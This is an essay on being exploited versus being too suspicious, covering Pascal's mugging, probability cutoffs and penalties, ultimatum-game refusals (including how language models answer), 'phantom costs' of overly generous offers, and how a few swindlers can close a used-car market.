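With *l* at one day and *g* at 1,000 quadrillion days, Pascal should accept unless the probability that the mugger is honest is less than about one in 1,000 quadrillion. His estimate is a hundred times higher than that. The mugger chose Pascal because he has heard that Pascal maximizes expected utility and puts no limit on how much utility he can have.

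*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that refusing all threats deals with the version of the story in which the mugger threatens to torture simulated people. It wouldn't help against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a trade that seems to benefit both sides. Pascal could adopt a rule against trading with magicians, but by his own calculation he would give up 99 happy days each time he refused. Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* in 2007 and wrote that he had no satisfactory solution.

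In 2014 the philosopher Nicholas Smith argued that a rational agent may ignore outcomes whose probability is below some very small cutoff, which can differ from one decision to another. Pascal could then ignore the mugger's promise, however large it was.

The main objection is that small chances add up. Suppose someone ignores any chance below one in a million. For a cent, he will agree to pay out $1,000,000 if a particular ticket wins a lottery with ten million tickets. If he judges each deal separately, a trader can make the same deal with him for every ticket. He collects $100,000 but owes $1,000,000, because one ticket is certain to win. The cutoff therefore exposes him to a Dutch book. Smith could let him use a lower cutoff here, but he would have to add up the ignored chances to know that he should lower it.

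The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty that grows with the promised reward. In a story where one person's choice decides the fate of *N* people, very few of them can be in that position, so the chance of being that person should shrink roughly in proportion to *N*. A promise a thousand times larger is then a thousand times less likely to be true, and the mugger gains nothing by raising it. Pascal reasoned similarly about money, but he mistakenly gave the same probability to every promise the mugger might make.

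Hanson's reason fits promises about huge numbers of people better than a promise of extra days for Pascal alone. The main objection to the penalty, though, is that it can make a person almost impossible to convince. Suppose Pascal starts with a one in 10³³ credence that the mugger is honest when he promises to help 10³⁰ people. The mugger then performs a miracle that is a trillion times more likely if he is honest than if he is lying. Pascal should still give him only a one in 10²¹ chance of being honest.

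Yet after the miracle, the expected number of people helped by paying would also be a billion, so an expected utility maximizer would pay while still almost certain that the mugger was lying. A steeper penalty would stop the maximizer from paying, but might also make it ignore good evidence of a real chance to help.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents the problem without magic. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer and appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's long-term future. A cutoff would still let the drinker refuse, but the penalty is harder to apply because the estimated size of that future rests on plausible facts about the world rather than the stranger's word.

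### What people refuse in ultimatum games

Experiments with the ultimatum game show that people will give up money to refuse a bad offer. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers, which left both players with nothing.

*Ultimatum Game* reports acceptance rates from one experiment. The last column multiplies each rate by what the proposer kept.

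| Offer to responder | People who accepted | Yudkowsky's rule | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | 100% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | 83% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | 71% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | 63% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | 56% | $1.80 |

People refused $4 offers about as often as the rule would, and refused lower offers much more often than it would. This made low offers very unprofitable for proposers, but it destroyed more money than the rule would have. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking accepted $4 about 92% of the time. A proposer facing only them would average $5.52 by offering $4 and $4.95 by offering an even split, so their refusals were too rare to discourage a slightly unfair offer.

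Responders were also far more likely to accept $2 when they knew the experimenter had forbidden any higher offer. This makes sense as a policy, because refusing can't persuade someone to offer more than the rules allow. The difference is harder to explain if people simply dislike getting less than others.

People refuse offers less often when refusing costs them more money. *Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (2011) found that rejection rates approached zero as the sums rose, even when the offers stayed the same share of the total. So when a lot of money is at stake, people lose less to suspicion than you would expect from the laboratory figures. But a proposer who knows this can make an unfair offer on a large sum with less risk of rejection.

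Norms also differ between places. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports that almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%. In parts of Papua New Guinea, people often rejected offers of more than half, partly because accepting a large gift would have put them in the giver's debt.

Language models vary even more. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models for the smallest share a responder should accept. The average answers ranged from 0.2% for GPT-5 mini to 47% for Mistral 7B. A proposer who knew which model she faced could offer GPT-5 mini almost nothing but would have to offer Mistral 7B nearly half. Five of the six models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the figures may not hold for larger ones.

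### Free money and hidden costs

People also refuse offers that seem too generous. Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray ran ten experiments with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran. *Too good to be true?* (Vonasch, 2024) describes one in which a stranger offered people a cookie, sometimes with money for eating it. Twice as many were willing to eat it when the stranger offered no money.

When someone seems unusually generous and gives no reason, people imagine a hidden drawback that would explain it. The researchers call this explanation "phantom costs". People were similarly unlikely to accept a lift home from someone who offered to pay them to take it, according to the University of Canterbury's *Sweet deals raise suspicions, Canterbury-led study shows*.

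The British Psychological Society's *Overly good deals put us off* reports that people became slightly more likely to take a job as the pay rose to about twice the normal wage. At extremely high wages they became less likely to take it, because their fears about the job outweighed the money.

This behaviour is consistent with the break-even rule, even though a cookie with $2 is better than a cookie alone. Suppose the cookie is worth $1 to someone, and a trick would cost him $50. If he thinks a free cookie has a 1% chance of being a trick, accepting is worth about 49 cents. With the $2, a sound offer is worth $3, but if the money makes him raise the chance of a trick to 10%, accepting costs him $2.30 on average. Whether he is right depends on how often strangers who pay people to eat cookies are dangerous, which the experiments don't measure. The drawbacks in the experiments were imaginary,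 so people who refused lost a cookie and some money.

An explanation can restore much of the lost trade. The Institute for Public Relations' *Do people see overly good deals as too good to be true* reports that people were ten times more interested in a cheap plane ticket when the seller explained the price. This helps an honest seller with a good reason, but a swindler can invent one, so explanations work best when the buyer can check them.

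Rachel McCloy, a psychologist quoted by Scientific American, suggests that people may not only fear a trick but also worry about owing the giver something, as in Papua New Guinea. Their suspicion seems to depend partly on who makes the offer. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch report that in earlier studies people also inferred hidden drawbacks when a robot was too generous, though less strongly than with a human.

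### How a few bad sellers can close a market

Suspicion also harms honest people. In *Paranoia*, Habryka (2025) starts from Akerlof's used-car market, where falling prices drive out the good cars, and argues that a fairly small number of dishonest sellers can ruin the market for everyone.

It can take surprisingly few swindlers. Suppose 100 people own sound cars worth $10,000 each to a buyer, and the lowest prices they would accept are spread evenly from $9,000 to $10,000. Three swindlers also offer worthless cars. Buyers know there are three worthless cars but can't tell which they are, so they will pay no more than the average value of the cars on offer.

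| Sound cars on sale | Worthless cars | What buyers will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | $9,709 |
| 71 | 3 | $9,594 |
| 59 | 3 | $9,519 |
| 52 | 3 | $9,454 |
| 45 | 3 | $9,380 |
| 38 | 3 | $9,268 |
| 27 | 3 | $8,993 |

At $8,993 no owner of a sound car will sell, so the market closes. With only two swindlers, the price would have settled at about $9,735, with roughly 74 sound cars still on sale. The trades that the third swindler helps prevent would have been worth $50,000 in total without any bad cars. Even at the first price in the table, the three swindlers together could have taken only about $29,000.

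The buyers make no mistakes, since each price is a car's average value to them. Weighted suspicion therefore closes this market as surely as fixed refusal would.

The obvious remedy is to have someone inspect the cars. Habryka thinks this works well until the swindlers also run the inspection business, and then the agency that certifies inspectors. Against opponents who can predict and corrupt whatever method a buyer relies on, he sees no clear solution. Instead, he says, people ignore the source of information, get rid of anyone they distrust, or become unpredictable.

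Ignoring a source is a fixed refusal of information. In 2020, Habryka stopped relying on almost anything from the CDC, the American public health agency, after he concluded that it was misleading people about masks. He was sure that many good scientists still worked there, but he couldn't tell which ones to trust. American courts withhold much of the evidence in a case from juries for a similar reason.

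Such rules can also keep out information that matters. During the Vietnam War, the CIA analyst Samuel Adams found what he considered strong evidence that the enemy had about 600,000 fighters, more than twice the accepted figure. He proposed a more cautious 500,000, but a senior colleague told him that his directorate couldn't use it because it wasn't official. The agency eventually accepted the military's numbers, and a conference settled on 299,000. A rule of using only official figures stops people from using numbers that suit them instead, but it doesn't help when someone has skewed the official figure itself.

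Purges of suspected enemies have a similar drawback, since they catch innocent people along with the guilty. The American loyalty investigations that began in 1947 harmed many people who had done nothing wrong, although some of the spies were real. The government executed Julius Rosenberg in 1953, and decoded Soviet messages it published in 1995 confirmed that he had run a spy ring.

Unpredictability makes an agent harder to exploit but also harder to trade with, because an honest partner needs to predict the agent as much as an exploiter does. Habryka gives the example of President Nixon, who wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war. A responder who publishes his odds of accepting each offer avoids part of the difficulty with trade, because a proposer can see that a fair offer is her best choice even though she can't predict any single answer.

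Habryka believes that paranoia explains much of why decisions have got worse in some fields despite better information. His historical cases show how that could happen, but he doesn't measure how often it does. He advises against being someone who forces others to be paranoid.
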